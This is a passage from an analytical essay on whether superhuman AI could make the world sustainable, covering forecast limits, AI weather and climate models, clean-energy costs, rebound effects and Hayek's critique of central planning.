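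Suppose a forecast error takes five days to spread from weather systems half the size of the largest to the largest themselves. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts the time for such a step to about 63 percent of the previous value. An error in the tiniest gust therefore reaches the largest systems in 5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) days, which adds up to 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. Each time observers halve the smallest size they can observe, they add one term to the sum. The tenth term adds less than two hours, and all later terms together add about three. Even a system that could see every gust on Earth would therefore be unable to forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead.

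The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, is that he used equations for flat, two-dimensional flow while stressing results for a pattern of turbulence that fits those equations poorly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large features of the weather may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest features. That would help a superhuman system, because a pressure system is easier to measure than a gust. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

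In their own experiment, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make two forecasts for every day of 2020, a total of 732. They compared each forecast with what happened, traced the error back through the model to the starting conditions, adjusted those slightly and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times. The adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error at ten days, and in a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days.

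But they could do this only because they knew the weather that followed. Their result shows that GraphCast can forecast a month of weather roughly correctly from some starting conditions, but not whether anyone could find those conditions in advance. Some of the adjustments also seem to have made up for faults in GraphCast itself, because when Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent after four days.

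Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that very small errors grow far too slowly in the AI weather models they tested, so the models lack the "butterfly effect" that Lorenz described. If GraphCast shares this defect, its long forecasts can't show that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

The same defect seems to be why AI weather models are so good. They learn from about forty years of reconstructed weather, and by many common measures they now beat the best physics-based models while using a tiny fraction of the computing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain the success with a simplified atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, forecast them well. Models trained on the full data behaved more like the real system, but their forecasts were about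 seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern, with useful forecasts for 9.3 days from the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time and only 2.0 days from the version that moves one hour at a time. Because the more accurate models were not trained on the small, fast motions, they learned the average effect of those motions without the errors that come from modeling them directly.

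This supports the knowledge premise in one respect, because it shows that an apparent limit on what machines can learn may be a limit of the method used. Before these models existed, one estimate held that forecasting from past records alone would require 10³⁰ years of them, far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years, but forty years proved enough. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today, whereas a neural network learns a general rule and can apply what happened in one region to another.

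The models have trouble with extremes that are unprecedented in their records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail causes this too, but don't claim to know. This weakness matters in a guide to sustainability because the next hundred years will probably bring a lot of unprecedented weather.

### From weather to climate

Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Kerala on 3 July 2060, but July will almost certainly be wetter there than January. Climate is the average and spread of the weather over many years, and it depends mainly on how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how easily heat escapes. Within weeks, a forecast's starting conditions stop being useful for predicting the weather on a particular day. The balance of heat depends little on those conditions, so errors in them have little effect on a projection of the average.

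Averaging also removes much of the remaining chaos. If the global temperature in a single year strays from the trend by about 0.1°C, and the years are independent, a thirty-year average strays by 0.1/√30, or less than 0.02°C. The years aren't quite independent, since a warm ocean stays warm for a while, but the errors still shrink as the averaging period gets longer.

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C. Much of that uncertainty comes from clouds, which are too small for global models to represent properly. A superhuman system could plausibly reduce it, because satellites have already collected decades of cloud images and more computing power allows finer simulations. Other uncertainties would be harder to reduce, because a small difference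 near a tipping point might determine whether an ice sheet collapses, and future emissions depend on people's choices.

AI climate models already exist, and some reproduce the average behaviour of the detailed simulations they were trained on. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more worried about these than about weather models. Developers usually blur the training data heavily, often to squares about 100 kilometres wide. In idealised tests, models with some variables missing failed to reproduce how a climate responds to an outside push. Greenhouse gases are such a push, so a model could match today's climate very well and still be wrong about how the climate will respond to them, which is what people most want to know. Training it on simulations of a warmer world might help, but it would then inherit the simulations' mistakes about clouds.

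### Too many answers to check

Even complete data might not be enough. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every law of nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. *Living together mind and machine intelligence* points out that Laplace meant this as a straw man. People almost never have complete data, and even with complete data and a perfect model, the number of calculations may grow exponentially.

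Bengio gives this as a reason to doubt that machines could become wildly more intelligent than people. He refers to NP-hard problems, for which every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. For example, when choosing nature reserves from 100 possible sites, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years, and ten more sites would make it take a thousand times longer. Even the known exact methods that avoid checking every combination take exponentially longer in the worst cases as sites are added.

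A LessWrong reader who answered Amodei thought that scale alone could make many such problems solvable. The reader imagined multiplying the world's energy production by 10¹⁵, to roughly the sun's total output, and making computers a million times more efficient. Together these would allow 10²¹ times as much calculation. But 10²¹ is about 2⁷⁰, so a computer checking every combination of possible nature reserves could handle only about 70 more sites in the same time.

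A better reply is that people rarely need the perfect answer. Suppose a government can afford 20 of the 100 sites and wants to protect as many species as possible. It can start with the site that has the most species, then keep adding whichever site contributes the most new ones. This method is quick, and mathematicians have proved that it always protects at least 63 percent as many species as the perfect choice would. It usually does far better. Nobody knows exactly which species live at each site, so even the choice calculated to be perfect might not protect the most species.

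Approximation doesn't always help. For some NP-hard problems, even a rough answer is about as hard to find as the exact one. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the estimate of today's conditions soon grow, making a forecast for next month unreliable. Still, for most of what sustainability requires, computational difficulty seems to be a weaker limit than lack of data.

### Materials, proofs and the choice of questions

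Materials science shows how easily people can mistake candidates for discoveries. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of work directed by AI. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop analyzed the data with colleagues and argued that none of the 41 was new. They thought that in many cases the laboratory had made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software had predicted. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly and with little help, which was an achievement, but the laboratory had trouble identifying what they had made.

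A claim about AI's effect on a whole laboratory fared worse. In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials after they began using an AI tool. The result attracted much attention, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. Neither case proves that AI can't find a good carbon-capture material. Such a material would have to exist as a powder that other chemists could make, and keep working after a thousand cycles in damp air.

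Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties, and Galaz and colleagues include it among the fields where AI has already contributed to breakthroughs. Mathematicians don't need laboratory equipment, and a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. Returns to intelligence should therefore be higher in mathematics than almost anywhere else. Success there is good evidence for the capacity premise, at least for one kind of intellectual work, but weaker evidence for the knowledge premise, because a proof doesn't supply measurements.

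AI may also affect which questions scientists ask. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, writing in *Nature* in January 2026, examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences and compared those that used AI with those that didn't. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics they collectively covered was almost 5 percent narrower. The narrowing is small, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who use it and those who don't. But an obvious explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, and ambitious scientists choose topics where they can get results.

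A superhuman system that anyone could aim at any question would make progress fastest on the questions people had already measured well, which could be a serious problem for sustainability. Weather has forty years of hourly global records, while the organisms in most soils have hardly any. The system could also work out which new measurements would be most valuable, and that is perhaps the most useful thing it could do for poorly measured questions, but someone would still have to collect the soil samples.

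## Would better inventions make the world sustainable?

The technology premise requires more than invention. If a chemist finds the perfect carbon-capture material, somebody must still manufacture it, enough people must use it to make a difference, and people must not use it as a reason to burn more coal.

### How solar power and batteries became cheap

Solar power and batteries are already well beyond the laboratory stage, and both have become much cheaper. The cost of solar power has fallen by 89 percent since 2010, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*, which reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Battery prices have fallen slightly more. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) puts the average pack price, adjusted for inflation, at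 about $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025. That is a fall of 16 percent a year, which halves the price about every four years.

Cheap batteries also let solar plants supply power after sunset. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that in sunny regions, round-the-clock power from solar plants with storage costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour. Power from new coal plants in China costs $70 to $85, and power from new gas plants costs more than $100. IRENA expects the cost of round-the-clock solar to fall by about another 40 percent by 2035. However, solar power without storage cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Balkan Green Energy News (2026) describes renewable costs overall as stabilising.

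In IRENA's report on 2025 costs, Dardour and Zamora (2026) estimate that renewable power avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions that year. Some of that reduction came from hydroelectric dams built before computers were invented. Even so, the world's total emissions have not clearly begun to fall.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in prices was due to invention. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) attributes the fall in grid-battery costs to larger-scale manufacturing and to better materials and production methods. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop to surplus factories, intense competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate batteries. Chemists in Texas described that material in 1997. A superhuman system might have found it years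 earlier, but companies would still have had to build the factories and learn to run them.

AI might speed up manufacturing too. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026), about half of the difference in battery costs between China and the European Union comes from China's more efficient production, which is due to more advanced automation. An AI that ran factories well could therefore do as much for sustainability as one that invented better technology.

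### What AI might save by 2035

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far AI could cut yearly emissions by 2035 in three sectors that together produce nearly half the world's total.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20 percent more of their capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes taste better and, in the higher case, cost no more | 0.9 to 3.0 |
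| Cars | More people share vehicles; electric cars become cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The total is 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes. On UNEP's best remaining path, yearly emissions fall by about 26 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2035, so AI would contribute between an eighth and a fifth of that reduction.

The electricity figure looks optimistic. Forecasts don't generate electricity, so the extra power has to come from better upkeep, better siting and electricity that grids now discard, and most grids discard much less than a fifth of their solar and wind power. More than half of the top estimate comes from food, on the assumption that substitutes will take 27 to 50 percent of the market for meat and dairy by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. AI might help design an excellent cheese from peas, but half the world's cheese-eaters would have to switch to it within nine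 years.

Stern and colleagues also measure the savings against a future in which governments keep their announced climate pledges, which is itself a generous assumption. They leave out the rebound effect and the use of AI in high-emission activities, and they haven't made their data public. But they cover only three sectors and assume AI much like today's. Their method is also more open than those of two earlier estimates, by Microsoft with PwC and by Google with BCG, which came from companies that sell AI.

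The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate: widespread use of existing AI tools in factories, buildings and transport would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) puts this at about 5 percent of energy-related emissions. Most of the savings come from routine improvements. Better control of heating and cooling saves around 10 percent of a building's energy, and better routes and driving save 5 to 10 percent of a vehicle's.

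The two estimates overlap little, apart from cars. Together they come to at most 6.8 billion tonnes, about a quarter of the cut that UNEP's path requires, before subtracting the data centres' emissions.

The IEA's 2026 report estimates that existing tools could save 13.5 exajoules of energy in 2035, no higher than its earlier estimate. That is roughly what Indonesia uses in a year and 3 percent of the 450 exajoules that the world's consumers use now. In 2025 the agency warned that nothing was yet driving adoption on this scale and that the real effect might be marginal. Most successes so far are isolated cases. Regulators let many electricity companies earn a set return on whatever they build, so a company may make more money from a new power line than from software that makes the line unnecessary.

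None of these figures includes breakthroughs, which are the main reason to want a superhuman system. The IEA describes an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations. One candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 percent. But even if that battery works, existing engines and power stations will still be there when it goes on sale.

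### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

Suppose that clean replacements for every power station, furnace, boiler and engine went on sale today at the same price as the dirty ones. Suppose also that equipment lasts 30 years, that its ages are evenly spread, and that owners replace each machine only when it wears out. Owners would replace one-thirtieth of the old stock each year. If emissions are now *E* a year, they would be *E*(1 − *t*/30) after *t* years, falling in a straight line to zero after 30 years.

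The emissions along the way equal the area of a triangle, ½ × 30 × *E*, which is 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Fifteen years is also the average time the old machines have left to run.

The IEA estimates that burning fuel released about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Fifteen years of that is 525 billion tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2021 was that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so the old equipment would raise warming by about 0.24°C, from 1.4°C to a little over 1.6°C. If the inventions took ten years to arrive and emissions stayed level in the meantime, emissions would total 875 billion tonnes over 25 years, and warming would reach about 1.8°C.

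Emissions from this equipment would be 17 percent lower after five years and 33 percent lower after ten. UNEP's path, which also counts other gases and sources, requires cuts of 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Perfect inventions, available immediately, would therefore roughly meet the 2030 target but miss the 2035 target.

Real equipment doesn't all last 30 years. If half of the emissions came from machines that last 15 years and half from machines that last 45, the total would still be 15 years' worth, but emissions would fall by 44 percent in the first ten years. After that, the long-lived half would keep emitting for decades. The machines' ages affect the total more. If all machines lasted 30 years but none were over 15 years old, nothing would wear out for 15 years and the total would rise to 22.5 years' worth. Many coal plants and steelworks in Asia are fairly new, so assuming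 an even spread of ages is probably too optimistic for heavy industry.

Retiring equipment early would cut emissions a great deal. If owners replaced equipment twice as fast, starting with the oldest, the old stock would be gone in 15 years and would emit only as much as it now does in 7.5 years, which saves about 260 billion tonnes. But somebody would have to bear the loss of useful life, which would average 7.5 years per machine and reach 15 years for the newest.

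Owners could choose to scrap equipment early without compensation if a new invention were cheap enough. The new machine would have to cost less in total than the old one costs to run, since the owner has already paid for the old one. For example, round-the-clock solar power at $54 per megawatt-hour is cheaper than power from a new coal plant, but it would not undercut an existing plant that costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run. If the solar price falls 40 percent, as IRENA expects, it will be about $32, and the owner would save money by closing the plant. The last few dollars of price cuts may therefore matter more than the first few hundred. A clean fuel that works in existing engines, or a filter that fits existing chimneys, could also avoid the need to scrap equipment.

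### When efficiency increases consumption

The English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it. This is the rebound effect, and its size depends on how strongly people respond to price.

If a machine becomes *f* times as efficient, each unit of the service it provides, such as cooling or driving, needs 1/*f* as much energy. If energy is the only cost, the price of the service is also divided by *f*. When the service becomes 1 percent cheaper, people use about *e* percent more of it, where *e* is the strength of their response, so dividing the price by *f* makes them use *f*ᵉ times as much. Total energy use therefore changes by a factor of *f*ᵉ⁻¹.

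With no response, doubling efficiency would halve energy use. If *e* is 0.3, it cuts energy use by about 38 percent, so people lose roughly a quarter of the expected saving. If *e* is 1, energy use stays the same. If *e* is 1.2, doubling efficiency raises energy use by about 15 percent, and further efficiency gains raise it more.

Measured rebounds for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries are mostly modest. A 2009 review by Steve Sorrell and colleagues found that extra use generally offset less than 30 percent of the savings. Poorer households may respond more strongly. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler studied a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances. They found that new refrigerators saved about a quarter as much electricity as planners had predicted, and new air conditioners increased electricity use. Rebound was only part of the reason.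 People ran their air conditioners more, but the new refrigerators were also larger.

Each of these studies covers only one service, but money saved on fuel also buys other things that take energy to make, and cheaper energy helps whole industries grow. In 2021 Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Such estimates rely heavily on models and are less certain than figures from household electricity bills.

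For AI itself, *e* seems to be above 1. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres built for AI used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If price alone explained the increase, *e* would be about 1.18. Price doesn't explain all of it, because people now use AI for more demanding work, such as making videos, but cheaper computing helped make that work practical.

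The formula can also be misleading when the price of energy is not the main limit on use. On a long drive, the main limit may be the driver's time. A self-driving car that used 10 percent less energy per kilometre would still use 8 percent more in total if its owner travelled 20 percent further because they could sleep on the way. The IEA says rebound effects, such as a shift from public transport to self-driving cars, could cancel AI's savings.

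The largest rebound might come from economic growth. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes work by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who added AI to a climate simulator. In the simulation, if AI eventually makes the world economy 25 percent larger, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Sterman gives the example of a family that buys an electric car, saves thousands of dollars a year on fuel and upkeep, and spends the money on flying to Disney World. The warming figures depend on the assumption that governments adopt no strong new climate policies.

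The IEA's growth figures are smaller and cover a shorter period. It estimates that AI could make the world economy 1.3 to 3.8 percent larger in 2035 than it would otherwise have been, which would raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 percent, or 6 to 19 exajoules. (The agency's summary puts the rise in energy demand at 1 to 4 percent, which is closer to its range for the economy.) Growth might use up anywhere from less than half to more than all of the 13.5 exajoules that AI tools could save. The agency cautions against simply subtracting the added demand from the savings, because the two estimates rest on evidence of different quality.

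O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that economic growth would probably far outweigh any efficiency gain. That is plausible if AI brings the explosive growth that some researchers predict, though at the IEA's rates the two would be closer to equal. O'Neill and colleagues recommend capping resource use. Under a firm cap, greater efficiency can't raise total use, whatever *e* is, and people get more cooling or driving from the same energy.

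Some rebound is welcome. A family that can afford its first refrigerator because refrigerators have become efficient will use more electricity, but its food will keep. The Brundtland report gave priority to such needs. The rebound still adds pressure on the planet, so the energy has to be clean.

### Oil companies can use AI too

Better inventions aren't necessarily cleaner, because the pattern-finding that locates good sites for wind farms can also locate oil. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced that cloud computing and machine learning could help raise output from Exxon's fields in Texas and New Mexico by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would release about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The production figure was a company forecast, and some of the oil would have replaced oil from elsewhere. It would also take 200 such projects to cancel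 the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes.

But burning oil and gas releases about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so if AI made them cheap enough to raise their use by 7 percent, the added emissions would cancel that whole saving. Stern and colleagues deliberately left such effects out, so their estimate covers only the good uses of AI.

Some uses of AI can both help and harm. AI can find leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from wells and pipelines. The IEA counts this among AI's benefits, but it also gives the company more gas to sell. AI can also predict when a machine is about to fail, so that engineers can repair it in time. In a coal plant, this could do harm by keeping the plant running longer. If all the world's dirty equipment ran for three extra years, it would emit 18 years' worth of emissions instead of 15, an extra 105 billion tonnes.

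### What remains to be invented

The journalist James Temple (2024) replied to Altman in *MIT Technology Review* that the promise to fix the climate rests on a misunderstanding of the problem. He argues that nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries can already clean up electricity, which ought to be the easy part. Yet the world's largest economy still made 60 percent of its electricity from fossil fuels. People have put trillions of dollars into power stations, steelworks, jets, boilers and cars, and few owners want to write off something that still works. Temple thinks better ideas alone won't change their minds, though he accepts that cheaper alternatives make hard decisions easier.

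He is largely right about electricity, and more clearly so now than in 2024, because batteries have since become cheaper. The sums above also support him, since most of those 15 years of emissions would come from equipment people already own, however good the replacements were. His case is weaker elsewhere, and he concedes that nobody has a clean and competitive way to make fertiliser or fly aircraft. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA had already lowered that share to about 35 percent in 2023.

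Steel, aviation and farming are among the difficult cases, and a superhuman chemist would have plenty to work on in each. In a blast furnace, carbon from coal pulls the oxygen out of iron ore and forms carbon dioxide, and clean electricity doesn't change that reaction. Hydrogen can do the same job and produces water instead, but it costs more in most places. In aviation, the problem is the weight of batteries. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of good battery pack holds about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. Electric motors waste less energy, which narrows the gap to roughly twenty to one. In farming, much of the pollution comes from the stomachs of cattle and the microbes in fertilised soil, so switching to clean electricity wouldn't remove it.

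The AI would also have to consider how an invention affects other environmental problems. In the late 1920s, refrigerators used gases that could poison their owners, so chemists developed CFCs, which were stable and harmless to breathe. When CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced many of them with HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Both inventions did what they were designed to do, but the technology premise requires total pressure to fall, so moving it from one planetary boundary to another doesn't count. Meat substitutes look attractive by this standard because they could free land and reduce nitrogen pollution as well as emissions.

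Carbon removal may benefit most from a better invention. At $500 a tonne, a plausible price for today's machines, the 320 billion tonnes of removal on UNEP's path would cost $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A material that cut the price to $100 would save $128 trillion. That would still leave a bill of $32 trillion, and hardly anyone pays to bury carbon dioxide unless a government requires it or they feel morally obliged to.

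## Could it work out policies and get them adopted?

A government that wanted companies to bury carbon dioxide would need a rule that achieved this at an acceptable cost and that voters, companies and other governments would tolerate. The policy premise requires both. Whether people should follow a machine's advice is a separate question from whether following it would work.

### The dispute over economic planning

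Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority, usually imagined as a committee, can find good policies for a whole economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't use its resources sensibly. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no real prices. Planners then can't tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a bridge or in a tractor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, recount the socialist reply. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up.

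Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that planners could never have all the facts, though he granted that if they did, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. The facts are scattered among millions of people, and many are local and short-lived, such as which lorry is coming back half empty. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, even if they don't know a mine has closed. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* quotes his conclusion that a planner working from statistics must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". It also asks readers to explain why, according to some economists, planned economies failed worst at farming. The reason is presumably that every field is different and the weather keeps changing.

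Lange returned to the dispute in an essay published posthumously in 1967. His answer to Hayek was now that a computer could solve the economy's equations in less than a second, and that the market was only a calculating device from before electronics.

### How fast the calculation grows

The statistician Cosma Shalizi checked whether a computer could do this in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He used linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. It finds the plan with the highest total value, given a fixed value for each good and fixed limits on resources. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* limits to respect and an acceptable error of *ε*, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of was that the number of steps grows in proportion to

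(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

If *m* grows along with *n*, this is roughly *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because the error appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet Union of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. A desktop computer in 2012 could handle that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously rounded that down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

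Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years was for a desktop computer. The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, perhaps ten million times as many as a good desktop did then. If the work could be divided perfectly among their processors, which it can't, computing the plan would take a little under an hour. But people also need goods, such as coats, at particular times. Listing each good separately for every week of the year multiplies the number of quantities by 52 and the computing time by 52^3.5, or about a million, so the calculation would then take about a century.

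Better mathematics might help more than better computers. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as *n*^2.37. With it, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 13 million times as long to solve, rather than 30 billion times. The method is still mainly of interest to theorists, but a superhuman mathematician might find a practical one. Shalizi himself described the difficulty as one of scale rather than principle in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012). He thought planning was entirely possible for a limited problem with good data and a clear goal.

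Some of Shalizi's other objections don't depend on the machine's speed. People lie to planners, and a factory manager who can make 100 tractors has a reason to report that he can make only 80, since that gets him an easier target. Shalizi knew of no good mathematical way to deal with this. Somebody also has to decide how many towels are worth one coat. And fixed costs, such as the fuel that a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk burns even when it is empty, make the planning problem a type that nobody has a fast general method for solving.

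### Can a machine know what the man on the spot knows?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn unwritten local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, and it lets the headquarters process far more data at once. In their model, a headquarters either controls *N* local businesses or leaves them to their managers. Central coordination makes a manager's effort *λ* times as productive, and a manager working alone can get a share *α* of what the effort would yield with the headquarters' help. If the headquarters can keep track of only *K* businesses, central control is certain to be better when

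*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Imagine a fisheries ministry with 100 similar harbours and an *α* of 0.2. If it can keep track of ten harbours, coordination must make effort about twelve times as productive before central control is sure to do better. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

This assumes that the harbourmasters' knowledge can move to the ministry. If it can't, the same model supports Hayek and leaves control with the harbourmasters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of knowledge moving, some older than modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines still handle rare situations badly, and that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence or innovation. The years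 spent replacing the world's energy system would be such a period.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also bring central knowledge to local businesses. A chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply that its local managers don't, and AI could give an independent café owner the same skills. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms. He has a point, because a cookie company can measure its success in dollars and close a shop that fails, but a government can't close a country that fails.

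Writers disagree about whether AI could replace markets. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. DBx (2026), of the blog Cafe Hayek, thinks AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. He quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which says that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not for lack of intelligence.

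Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the fullest version of this view. One of its examples is a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something but can't say how she knows. A machine might be able to do this too, because the article admits that people once thought driving depended on the same kind of knowledge, and cars now drive themselves. Its example of the Walkman is more convincing. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched one in 1979 anyway and people loved it. No planner could have collected data on this preference beforehand, because people hadn't formed it yet. Similarly, nobody knows whether half the world's cheese-eaters would take to cheese made from peas, not even the cheese-eaters. A superhuman system could find out by selling some, but it would then be using a market instead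 of replacing one.

Many environmental goals don't require replacing the market. Shalizi points out that Kantorovich's method can treat a limit on pollution like any other limit. The calculation then gives the limit a "shadow price", the value of the extra goods that slightly more pollution would allow. A government can get a similar price without the calculation by capping total emissions and letting companies trade permits. In 1990 the United States did this for sulphur dioxide from power stations. Many owners complied by buying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which railways had begun to carry cheaply, and the programme cost much less than forecasters had expected. The government had to choose the cap, but it didn't need to work out how each power station should meet it.

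Hayek's argument is therefore strong against a machine that plans the whole economy but weak against one that recommends a cap on carbon dioxide. It has more force where one unit of nature can't replace another. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, but a marsh in Kent doesn't help birds that nest in Senegal. A ministry in charge of marshes would need a lot of local knowledge, some of it held by people who want to drain them.

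### When people disagree about what the problem is

Governments know little about which of their climate policies work. In 2024 Annika Stechemesser and colleagues used machine learning to search for sudden falls in emissions in 41 countries, which had introduced some 1,500 climate policies since 1998. They found only 63 large reductions, often in places where governments had combined several measures. Their method would miss a policy that worked slowly, so 63 may be too low. An AI that could identify the policies that work would be valuable even if it never thought of a new one.

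That kind of question has a right answer, at least in principle. In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that many policy questions have no right answer. They called a problem "tame" if everyone agrees what would count as solving it, as with an equation or a chess puzzle. In a "wicked" problem, people disagree about what the problem is, and each way of stating it implies a solution. If a cod stock is collapsing, a conservationist may say there are too many boats, and a skipper may say there are too many seals. A villager may blame foreign trawlers, and an economist may say the problem is that skippers don't pay for the fish they catch. Proving that boats took more cod than seals did would not settle the disagreement, because the villager also cares whose boats took it.

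Rittel and Webber added that a wicked problem is never finally solved, and that every attempt to solve it has lasting effects. For example, a city that demolishes houses to build a motorway can't simply reverse the decision if the motorway turns out badly. Later critics, including Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, have objected that no sharp line divides wicked problems from ordinary political ones. That seems right, but the concept is still useful without one.

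In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) applies the distinction to AI. Turning a wind farm's turbines to produce the most electricity is a tame problem. Reducing pesticide use looks tame but is wicked. Drones that spray precisely use less pesticide, but most small farmers can't afford them, so the technology favours large single-crop farms, which are a large part of why people use so much pesticide. Pérez-Ortiz concludes that present AI methods are poorly suited to wicked problems because the methods need a fixed goal and a stable system.

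A strong AI would not have to be so literal-minded, and could predict what the drones would do to small farms and warn people before anyone bought them. Pérez-Ortiz also distinguishes problems that are hard because people lack knowledge from problems that are hard because people disagree about values, and a superhuman system could help a great deal with the first kind. She cites a study of a computer model of the world economy and environment, in which six of 21 proposed policies produced most of the improvement. If such a model were accurate, governments could stop arguing about the other fifteen, though they could still disagree about whether the six were fair.

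### One hundred countries

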